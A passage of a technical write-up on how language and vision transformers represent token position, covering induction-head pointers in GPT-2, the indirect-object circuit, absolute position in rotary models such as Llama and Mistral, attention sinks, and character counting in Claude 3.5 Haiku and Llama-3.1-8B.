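The circle's term peaks at the correct position, $s = j+1$, but the axis term keeps growing with $s$ and shifts the combined peak towards later tokens. With the numbers used earlier ($R = 10$, $c = 0.01$, one turn every 512 positions), the peak comes 0.7 tokens too late for $j = 100$ and 3.3 tokens too late for $j = 500$. Ignoring the axis would remove this error, but the head then couldn't distinguish position 41 from position 553, a full turn later.

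A bigger problem is that the cosine is nearly flat around its peak. To give each neighbour half as much attention as the target, the head would have to multiply the scores by 92, not counting the usual division by 8. The faint, fast circle from the earlier example would need a factor of only 2.4, but its peak recurs every eight tokens. If the head combined the two, the helix could narrow down the region and the circle could pick out the token within it. So a precise pointer needs the fast, faint parts of the position embeddings as well as the main helix.

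This fits poorly with the averaging experiment on previous-token heads. When neighbouring words share one averaged position embedding, a pointer copied in layer 0 doesn't distinguish them, yet GPT-2 repeated "apple orange" in the right order. A duplicate-token head in a later layer might still copy a usable pointer, because the first layers restore some of the word order.

Repeated words are another difficulty. If "Mrs" also occurs at position 100 and the duplicate-token head attends equally to both copies, it copies the average of $p_{40}$ and $p_{100}$. On the circle that average points to position 70, so the induction head attends to 71, which is unrelated to "Mrs". In the key version, the tokens at 41 and 101 both carry a copied "Mrs", so both match. L0H1, one of the three duplicate-token heads, attends exponentially less to more distant copies, which would reduce the averaging but also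 shorten the distance over which the pointer works.

It is therefore no surprise that the pointer version seems to form less easily, as the illustrated guide *Induction heads* reports.

### Looking for the pointer in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues describe the pointer mechanism in one paragraph, without measurements. Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 small using path patching (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Path patching tests whether the model's prediction depends on the connection between a chosen head and another component. It runs the model on one sentence, replaces what the head passes to that component with what it would have passed on a different sentence, and checks whether the prediction gets worse.

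The test sentences mention one name twice, and the replacement activations came from sentences with three different names. When all three names differ, a duplicate-token head has no earlier copy to point to, so the replacement should have erased any pointer. Patching the inputs to the induction heads' keys showed that the main contributors were the previous-token heads L4H11 and L2H2. Patching the inputs to the queries had no significant effect. The induction heads therefore use the key version here. The test covers only short sentences from a few templates, so it doesn't show whether other heads use pointers in longer texts.

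The attention scores around the target could also help distinguish the two versions. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, and measured the scores of L5H1, the head that matched repeats most strongly. Tokens within two places of the current token's earlier occurrence scored higher than those four or more places away, and tokens after it scored higher than tokens before it. Both versions predict this, since both aim one place after the earlier occurrence. Comparing the token just before that occurrence with the token three places after it would be more informative. Each is two places from the target, so a pointer on a circle should score them equally. In the key version, the later token should score higher, because only tokens after the earlier occurrence can have attended back to it.

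L5H1 also needs more than a single matching token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compares it with L5H5, another induction head in the same layer. On random tokens, L5H1 gave less than 30% of its attention to the induction target when one preceding token matched, and over 70% with longer matches. In real text, replacing the second-to-last matching token cut its attention from 55% to 5%, while L5H5 kept 43%. A simple pointer can't explain this, because the duplicate-token head finds its address by matching only the current token. L5H1's queries must also contain information about the preceding token, which the head can use without pointer arithmetic.

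Small trained models also learn the key version. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model with nine heads per layer learned to find and copy repeated vectors. When its loss dropped, the heads in layer 0 became previous-token heads and those in layer 1 became induction heads.

### Which heads can read position

A pointer would require induction heads to read position vectors in both their queries and their keys. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures from the weights alone how well each component of GPT-2 can read what each earlier one writes, and it treats the position table as one of the writers. If $W$ is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix through which another reads from it, the coupling coefficient is

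$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the writer uses one direction and the reader another at an angle of 60 degrees, $C$ is 0.5, the cosine of the angle. With many directions, $C^2$ is the average squared cosine between reading and writing directions, weighted by the strength of each. If the two components had random orientations, the expected $C^2$ would be exactly 1/768 in GPT-2 small, whatever the strengths. The map also calculates how much $C^2$ varies by chance, and treats a pair as clearly coupled or clearly avoiding each other if it lies at least two standard deviations from 1/768.

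By this measure, the heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position table $W_{pos}$ more strongly than chance, and almost all other heads read it less strongly than chance. The five heads that Adler and colleagues found writing a second position code are also in layers 1 and 2. The induction heads are in later layers, among the heads that read the table weakly. This is evidence against a pointer made of rows of $W_{pos}$, but not against one that uses the second code.

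The map's low coupling to position in layer 0 is harder to explain, because the overlaps described earlier show that the layer's query and key matrices pick up the main position directions far more than chance. The low coupling doesn't mean that these heads don't use position, since several differences in method could account for it. The map pools queries, keys and values, so a head that uses position to decide where to attend but doesn't copy it would look less positional. $C$ also weights each direction by strength, so a head can have access to position and still score low if it reads tokens much more strongly. If the map includes LayerNorm's gains in the reading matrices, they would lower the score further, because in layer 0 they shrink the position-heavy channels. $C$ also leaves out the query biases, which give heads 1 and 7 of layer 0 much of their preference for recent tokens.

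The map recovers the known copying circuit without using any text. For each of the five induction heads, L4H11 ranks first among the heads that write to its keys. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks also puts all five in one group of 30 heads. To test this group, the study fed GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them, and defined the induction gain as the average loss on the original block minus the average loss on the copy. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing random groups of the same size and layers removed 1.9%, and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. These results show which heads matter for copying, but couplings show only which connections are possible, not what passes through them.

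### Deleting two directions

The same study then asks which directions in the residual stream copying depends on. It adds up the squared couplings of each direction with all the attention and embedding matrices and keeps the ten leading directions. From these it picks the two with the highest ratio of position to token coupling:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{pos}v\rVert^2/\lVert W_{pos}\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Ev\rVert^2/\lVert W_E\rVert^2}$$

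For Pythia, the study replaces $W_{pos}$ with the average mid-layer activation at each position, measured on random tokens. It then deletes the chosen pair from the residual stream before every layer and before the final output.

For comparison, it also deletes the two main directions of the position matrix and the two main directions of ordinary activations. Each cell shows the share of the induction gain that the deletion destroys and, in brackets, the rise in loss on ordinary text in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

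| Model | Pair chosen by the ratio | Main position pair | Main activation pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 31.3% (+0.4) | 87.4% (+7.0) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 2.3% (+0.1) | 88.5% (+7.7) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 2.0% (+0.0) | 86.6% (+3.4) |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% (+8.1) | 32.1% (+4.2) | 42.0% (+3.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 87.9% (+6.5) | 78.0% (+7.2) |
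| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 68.1% (+9.3) | 84.5% (+8.2) |

Copying in GPT-2 medium and large hardly depends on the main position pair. In a helix, that pair very probably includes at least one of the two directions of the slow circle, and a pointer that rotates within the circle needs both. So these two models can't rely on the slow rotation for copying. The 31.3% in GPT-2 small is more compatible with a pointer, but damage to its early previous-token heads could cause the same loss. The deletion also leaves the rest of the position signal in place, including the faint, fast waves.

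The chosen pair's role is less clear. The pair overlaps only partly with the main position directions in all six models, so its large effect doesn't come from them. A high ratio of position coupling to token coupling also doesn't guarantee much position information. A direction with a position coupling of 0.004 and a token coupling of 0.0004 has a ratio of 10, so it ranks above one with couplings of 0.2 and 0.05, whose ratio is 4. The pair could therefore carry something else that copying depends on.

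Deleting the chosen pair also harms text prediction in general. A 1.6-nat rise in loss multiplies perplexity by five, and a 3.4-nat rise multiplies it by thirty. But another control shows that general damage can't explain the whole effect in GPT-2. Deleting the two channels with the largest activations from GPT-2 large raised text loss by 1.8 nats, more than deleting the chosen pair did, yet the induction gain grew by 19%. In GPT-2 small, the same control raised text loss by 4.2 nats and destroyed only 57.5% of the gain.

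In Pythia, the deletion damages almost everything the model can do, so it doesn't isolate copying. Loss rises by 8 to 10 nats, which leaves the model little better than guessing, if at all, since guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The first token may be part of the cause. Its vector is often very long, so it can dominate an average taken at each position, and deleting its direction would disturb the attention sink. In Pythia-6.9B, the chosen pair overlaps strongly with the channels that have the largest activations (the largest cosine between the two planes is 0.84), but in Pythia-2.8B this cosine is only 0.21, and text loss rose even more.

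### The position signal in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small also uses a position signal to choose between names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names, where a logit is a token's score before the final softmax, and found that the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. This difference makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

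They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) in layers 7 and 8 carry the result to the last token of the sentence, where they alter the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first stood. To separate this token signal from the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using other names in the same places leaves only the position signal intact. Starting the sentence with "When John and Mary" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Making Mary the giver inverts both. The six combinations gave these logit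 differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the table with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

$S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{tok}$ encodes the token signal the same way, with 0 for unrelated names. Position contributes 70% of the predicted difference, and when the two signals conflict, the prediction follows position.

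The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop produced by altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions caused less than 8%. The S-inhibition heads must therefore get the token signal elsewhere, perhaps directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

### Absolute position, distance or order

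"Position" could mean the absolute place of the first "John", its distance from the second, or whether it came before or after "Mary". Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, which shift all the names equally. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the outputs encoded absolute position precisely enough to separate two names two tokens apart, they should have stopped working after a shift of a few tokens. The researchers expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two "Johns", but did not test this.

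*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested it with autoencoders trained on the combined head outputs of each layer. It found three features in layer 5 whose removal noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name and distinguish whether its earlier occurrence came before or after the word "and".

Two patching experiments that didn't use the autoencoders support this reading. Both replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences, then measured how much of the logit difference remained. On this scale, 100% is the normal difference and 0% is the difference when those outputs are set to zero. In the first experiment, the altered sentences had different names, an added opening such as "It was a nice day", and extra text between the two mentions of the name. This changed the absolute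 positions and the distance between the mentions but kept the order around "and", and 93% of the difference remained. In the second, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and just 43% remained.

So the signal in these layers is order relative to a particular word, not absolute position or distance. GPT-2 may get part of it from ordinary copying. In "John and Mary", "and" follows "John", so an induction head at the second "John" attends to "and" and copies it, which already reveals that "John" came first. Such a head depends on position only through its previous-token heads.

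The remaining 43% is ambiguous. "Alongside" has much the same role in the sentence as "and", so the features may still respond to it weakly. There may also be a more general signal for the first or second name. Sentences that list the names with only a comma between them could help separate these explanations.

Later work treats the signal as a choice between two values. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, approximated the activations in the circuit as

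$$a \approx \bar a + u_{IO} + u_S + u_{Pos}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation, $u_{IO}$ and $u_S$ depend on the two names, and $u_{Pos}$ has one value if the indirect object comes first and another if it comes second. These approximations kept enough information for GPT-2 to do the task, and the other sets of attributes tested did no better. The result is consistent with a signal for the names' order, but it can't show whether "and" matters, because in sentences of this form the second name is also the one after "and".

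The duplicate-token heads are the least understood part of the circuit. The experiments with "and" changed only layers 5 and 6, but two of these heads, L0H1 and L3H0, are in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues supposed that the duplicate-token heads copy the position of the first "John", but did not check whether the heads' value and output matrices copy position embeddings. Because the S-inhibition heads combine all the sources, the experiments with longer openings also rule out the duplicate-token heads passing on an absolute position. No one has tested whether they pass on a distance.

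## Position in models with rotary embeddings

A rotary model adds no position vector to its input, so information about position can enter the residual stream only through the attention weights, which determine what each head copies.

A rotary model can write position into the residual stream only if the tokens differ. Filling GPT-2's window with "hello" reveals the helix, but in a rotary model without a start token, the same prompt would give 1,024 copies of one vector. All the value vectors are identical and the attention weights add up to 1, so each head outputs the same vector at every position, regardless of how the rotations change the weights. The MLPs then receive identical vectors and return identical outputs, and the same holds in every later layer.

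One different token is enough. Suppose a start token precedes the "hellos" and a head attends evenly to everything up to the current token. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{i+1}\,v_{\text{start}} + \frac{i}{i+1}\,v_{\text{hello}}$$

The start token's share is 50% at position 1, 9% at position 10, 1% at position 100 and 0.1% at position 1,000. The output changes quickly at first and then very little, so late positions are much closer together than early ones.

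Activations in LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, have a similar shape. Ning and colleagues gave it 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens, each with a start token. As with GPT-2, they scaled the vectors to length 1, averaged them over passages and middle layers, and ran PCA. The early positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later positions, with no sign of GPT-2's waves. The pattern fades after the first few components, so it probably occupies few dimensions.

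The cloud could still hide some order, because averaging over 64 passages reduces random differences between texts only to about an eighth of their size. Ning and colleagues leave open whether the rotations produce the tail or whether the heads' outputs stabilize as they average over more tokens. The example above uses no rotation, so averaging alone could produce a tail.

### Measuring absolute position in attention

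The start of the text also stands out in attention. Valeria Ruscio, Umberto Nanni and Fabrizio Silvestri measured how much a head's attention depends on absolute position in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position $i$ and a source position $j$. They first fitted a baseline with one free number for every distance $i-j$, then added $i$ and $j$ themselves as predictors. The measure is the gain in explained variance:

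$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The gain is zero if only distance matters. Rotations produce a sum of cosines, so the baseline needs a separate number for each distance. A straight line would fit that sum badly, and some of the error could look like an effect of absolute position.

The baseline can already fit any function of $i-j$, so adding both $i$ and $j$ contributes only one linear term. The measure therefore detects attention that rises or falls steadily along the text, but it would mostly miss a wave like the one in GPT-2's position embeddings.

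The effect is small on average. On Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens, the mean gain was between 0.012 and 0.018 in the models tested, or 1 to 2% of the variance. The strongest heads reached 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. Llama-3.2-1B had about the same mean gain on random tokens as on real text, so the effect doesn't come from the content that tends to appear at each position.

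The gain is also concentrated at the start of the window. In Llama-3.2-3B, it is 0.296 for the first five query positions, 0.080 for positions 5 to 11 and 0.003 from position 200 on. GPT-2's helix keeps positions distinct along the whole window, but the absolute position that this measure detects in rotary models mostly marks the start.

### The causal mask and the residual stream

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the effect to two sources. One is the causal mask. The softmax divides by a sum over the tokens the query can attend to, and this sum has more terms later in the text. Suppose each step back halves a token's weight before the division. The current token then gets 100% of the attention at position 0, 67% at position 1, 57% at position 2 and about 50% from position 8 on. Absolute position therefore affects attention even though the scores depend only on distance, but its influence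 soon fades because the sum approaches a limit.

The other source is the residual stream. If earlier layers have written something into it that varies with position, the queries and keys of later layers contain that too.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models to separate the sources. Without the mask, every query's sum has the same number of terms, so they attributed the remaining $\Delta R^2$ to the residual stream. The stream's share depends heavily on how they averaged it.

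| Model | Average over all heads | First five positions only | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 51% | 66% |

The calculations behind these columns must differ in more than how they average over layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the stream's share is between 50% and 70% in every layer, so no weighted average of the layers could be 35%. Qwen has the lowest share in all three columns, but the order of Llama and Mistral changes.

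The paper attributes the differences to architecture, citing Qwen's adjusted rotation speeds and Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back a head can attend. But it tests only one model of each design, so any other difference between the models could be responsible. Mistral's window also spans several thousand tokens, so it has no effect on a text of 256. The comparison within the Llama family is cleaner. The total effect is about the same at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, while the stream's share rises from 18% to 35% and then 36%.

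The split assumes that the two sources add up, so that removing the mask leaves the stream's contribution unchanged. Ruscio and colleagues call this approximate, but it may not hold even approximately. The models learned to process text from left to right. Without the mask, every token also attends to later tokens in every layer, which changes the residual stream. For positions 5 to 11 in Llama-3.2-3B, removing the mask raised the gain from 0.080 to 0.090. This would make the mask's share negative, although the difference is within the margin of error.

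Their indirect check compares two ways of disabling the rotations: switching them off and shuffling their speeds. The effect grew by similar factors in Llama (2.9 and 2.7), but the factors were not very close in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4). Neither change was combined with removing the mask, so the check gives little evidence about whether the sources of positional information are additive.

It is also unclear exactly what the split describes. The paper's formulas define $\Delta R^2$ for scores before the softmax, and the softmax sum can't affect those within the same layer. Removing the mask should then change nothing in layer 0, yet the stream's share in layer 0 of Mistral is only about 50%. This suggests that the measurements used attention weights after the softmax. If so, the sources could be separated without modifying the model. The logarithm of an attention weight is the raw score minus the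 logarithm of the softmax sum, so one could apply the measure to raw scores and to log weights from the same run and compare the results.

### Removing one direction

Position was hard to remove from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B. Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicts a token's position, which lowered the average $\Delta R^2$ by only 3%. Zeroing the outputs of the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered it by 8%, and zeroing those of 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. They conclude that the stream's position signal is spread over many directions.

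The 3% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the paper's estimate, the stream accounts for only 18% of the effect in this model, so even a perfect deletion could not remove much more than that. Deleting a single direction is also a demanding test, since GPT-2's helix has three main directions and would keep two of them. Deleting the best 10 or 30 position directions from both kinds of model would be a fairer comparison.

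### The start token and the first position

In GPT-2 small, the attention sink depends on the first row of the position table and hardly at all on the first word. Rotary models have no such row, and in some of them the sink moves with the start token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved this token to position 8, the head that attended to it most gave it 92% of its attention on average in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral-7B.

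However, with an ordinary token at position 0 and the start token at position 8, one head in Llama-3.2-1B still gave position 0 an average of 59% of its attention. A head can't give 92% of its attention to one token and 59% to another, so different heads must favour the two positions.

When a random uncommon token replaced the start token at position 0, the sink there fell below 5% in Llama-3.2-1B, which is hard to reconcile with the 59%. The paper reports a value below 40% for Mistral after the same replacement, but this doesn't show a drop, because the start token had received only 27% in unchanged text. Other results also conflict with the idea that the sink depends only on the start token. Qwen-2.5-3B has no start token and still has a head that gives position 0 nearly all of its attention. When Ning and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B each token in its vocabulary on its own, the vast majority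 developed the very long vector that usually accompanies a sink. Any first token attends only to itself, and LLaMA-7B may use this as a cue.

The first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer is determined by which token it is. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral, this vector was identical across eight prompts with the same start token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector's length grows from 1.1 at the input to 594 by layer 5. Later tokens that attend to the first token all copy the same content from it, so the amount they copy can indicate how near the start they are, as in the "hello" example.

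Ruscio and colleagues tested whether this fixed vector supplies the stream's position signal. When they gave the start token another token's embedding, the stream's contribution at the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. But they ran this test with the causal mask removed, which lets the first token attend to the whole text, so its vector is no longer fixed. The result therefore shows that the start token matters in the altered model, but only suggests that it matters in the normal one. Replacing the first token's vector in layer 11 alone lowered the contribution by 22%, while replacing it in every layer raised it by 28%.

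### Previous-token heads from fast rotations

Rotary models don't need any of this to find the previous token, because the rotations can do it within a single head. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, describe how. Let every token have the same key $k$, and let every query be that key turned back by one step in each pair of numbers. After the rotations, the query at position $i$ lines up exactly with the key at $i-1$, and the score for a source at position $j$ is

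$$\sum_m |k_m|^2\cos\bigl(\theta_m(i-j-1)\bigr)$$

Here $k_m$ is the part of the key in pair $m$, and $\theta_m$ is the angle by which that pair turns at each position.

The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. Its contribution drops by 46% one position away from the target, whereas a dot product on the slow circle of GPT-2's idealised helix drops by less than 0.01%. The fast pair can therefore separate neighbours without large weights. It could not single out the target on its own in a long text, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so its contribution 44 positions before the target is 99.98% of its value at the target. In Gemma 7B, a Google model with heads of 256 numbers, the next pair turns by 0.93 radians per token. Its contribution at that distance is −99% of its value at the target, which cancels the fastest pair's contribution. With enough pairs, only the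 target gets a high score from all of them.

Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble this construction. They measured the lengths of the queries and keys in each pair, which limit how much the pair can add to a score. In most heads, most of the length is in slow pairs, whose angle changes little between nearby tokens, so these heads can match content largely regardless of distance. Heads 5 and 8 in the first layer are unusual in using the fastest pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one.

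Some heads combine the two uses. One attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Its fast pairs appear to check the distance. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a band of slow pairs makes the head attend to the start token by default.

They also prove that a head without any position encoding cannot be a previous-token head. Repeated tokens have identical keys, so the head can't prefer one copy over another. The proof assumes that the head's input contains no position information, but in GPT-2 the residual stream supplies it.

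The fastest pairs are convenient but not essential, since models can evidently learn to use slower pairs when the fastest are missing. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch and left the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated, so the fastest remaining pair turned by about 0.1 radians per token. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.459 with those pairs unrotated, 4.463 with all pairs rotated and 4.859 with none rotated. On a collection of instructions, it was 6.468, 6.443 and 6.643, respectively.

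Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, extended the explanation to Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the token a fixed number of places back. A plot of such a head's attention shows a diagonal line, the "slash". They found such heads for distances below five in both models and in Gemma 7B, the third model they studied.

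In these heads, the queries or the keys are almost the same for every token. At least one of the two has, on average, more than 90% of its squared size along a single direction. When both are nearly constant, the score reduces to

$$\sum_m A_m\cos\bigl(\theta_m(i-j)+\varphi_m\bigr)$$

where the strengths $A_m$ and the phases $\varphi_m$ hardly depend on the tokens. The phases determine at which distance the waves peak together. Leaving some of the fast pairs unrotated weakened the pattern most, some of the medium pairs less, and some of the slow pairs least.

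Near-constant queries and keys arise differently across models. In layer 0 of Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a common direction, which the heads' matrices extract. In Qwen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-constant queries and keys to large query and key biases. The rotary embedding then rotates the vectors these biases produce, whereas GPT-2's biases depend on position information already in the residual stream.

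A rotary head with constant queries and keys should also avoid the error that GPT-2's early previous-token heads make when a word occurs twice in a row, because its attention scores don't depend on whether two tokens match. Cheng and colleagues did not test doubled words, but on prompts of random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their usual attention at the same distance, and many had more than usual.

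### Evidence from images

The most direct comparison of the two schemes comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, by Mahmoud Mannes and colleagues, studies four models that add a learned position vector to each patch, four rotary models and one that uses both schemes. The models divide each image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches.

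In the models with position vectors, a small set of sparse autoencoder features tiles the grid, and most of these features cover one or two rows or columns. To test them, the researchers trained a linear probe to read each patch's exact position from the residual stream. In their main model, the probe was 99.7% accurate on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. Zeroing the 20 positional features cut its accuracy to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%.

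However, the autoencoder had missed some of the position signal. When the researchers zeroed the features and then added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the probe recovered to between 57% and 93% in the four models. Position can therefore also be read from outside the features, but the models do use them. Exchanging the features between patches of the same image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than exchanging them with the patch at the same position in another image.

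The rotary models had no comparable features. Their most selective features were far less tied to a row or column, and the autoencoder distorted the spatial structure even with every feature left in place, so Mannes and colleagues edited the rotations instead. Each attention head rotates half of its dimension pairs according to the patch's row and the other half according to its column. Switching off the row rotations reduced a row probe's accuracy to chance, while a column probe's accuracy stayed within 7 points of normal.

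Rotary models can also restore position after losing it. When the researchers turned off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and left them on in later blocks, the models recovered 50% to 71% of their normal spatial structure by block 11. Spatial structure means how closely the similarity between patches follows their distance on the grid. The models with position vectors recovered almost none of it after the researchers zeroed their positional features at block 2.

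Rotary embeddings encode only the offsets between patches, so the model must infer absolute location from the edge of the image. Probes on the input to block 4 identified the row or column of the outermost patches 95% to 100% of the time, but that of central patches only 14% to 56% of the time. Attention can detect that a patch at the edge has neighbours on only one side.

The start of a text may play the same role, since it is the only edge that a language model with a causal mask can detect. The position signal is clearest there in both LLaMA's tail and the measurements of attention. Otherwise, the image results carry over poorly to text. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so the probes fell to chance when all rotations were off. A rotary language model would still get some position information from the mask. Texts can also be thousands of tokens long, while every image here had 196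 patches. The lack of positional features doesn't carry over either, since Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of the text. Mannes and colleagues make no claims about language models.

A probe's success at reading information from a model does not show that the model can use it. In the model with both position vectors and rotations, turning off the rotations slightly raised a probe's accuracy at reading exact positions, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The model could not use the position vectors in place of the rotations, even though they were still easy to read.

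### Counting characters

Language models can also compute positions that no position scheme supplies. For example, in text with a fixed maximum line width, predicting where a line ends requires the number of characters since the last line break. This count restarts on every line and depends on the lengths of the tokens as well as how many there are.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in the current line. The model represents this count along a rippled curve in its residual stream. The token embeddings contain information about each token's length. Heads in layer 0 attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head uses its attention to the line break to make a rough estimate of the count, based on an average of about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually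 long or short tokens. If a head attends only to the line break for 5 tokens and then spreads its attention over up to 10, full attention to the line break gives an estimate of about 20 characters, and no attention to it indicates at least 15 tokens, or about 60 characters.

The output of each layer-0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers account for 97%. Claude's curve is therefore the sum of many small contributions, whereas GPT-2's helix is already present in its position embedding table.

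Claude then compares the count with the width of earlier lines. The query-key matrix of a "boundary head" rotates the curve for the count so that each value lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets. A GPT-2 head could use the same kind of rotation to find a fixed offset on the position helix, but there is good evidence that heads in Claude do rotate one curve to match another.

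Interventions confirm that the model uses the count. Deleting the count's subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether Claude ended the line. Inserting "@@", which marks a new starting point in listings of code changes, made some counting heads attend to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly.

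This doesn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes token positions. The heads have to locate the last line break and estimate how far back it is, and they could do that with either rotary or learned position embeddings.

### Reshaping the curve

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is known to use rotary embeddings. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and three directions captured 96.8% of the variance between the averages. As the count increases, the averages circle in two of these directions and rise almost steadily in the third, so the curve is close to a helix. Deleting the three directions sharply increased line-break errors, while deleting three random directions had almost no effect.

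They then tested whether a more regular helix would improve the model's predictions. They trained a small set of extra weights to pull the average vector for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, while controlling the spread around each average. This training never used the model's predictions. For comparison, they trained another set of weights in the usual way, on the correct line breaks. The fit in the table is the share of the variation between tokens that an ideal helix explains, and the error is the average distance from the correct width.

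| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix | Error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69% | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 73% | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the shape | 93% | 7.3 |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error. This version still did worse than the other trained version, and most of the difference came from texts with few earlier lines to learn the width from. With five or more such lines, the two versions differed by about 0.4 characters.

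But the neater helix doesn't explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained version into the unchanged model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Training on line breaks also gave the lowest error while hardly changing the helix. The additional weights must have improved something else, and copying other directions or later layers recovered much of the gain. The deletion experiment is therefore better evidence that Llama uses the helix than the improvement from training the helix's shape.
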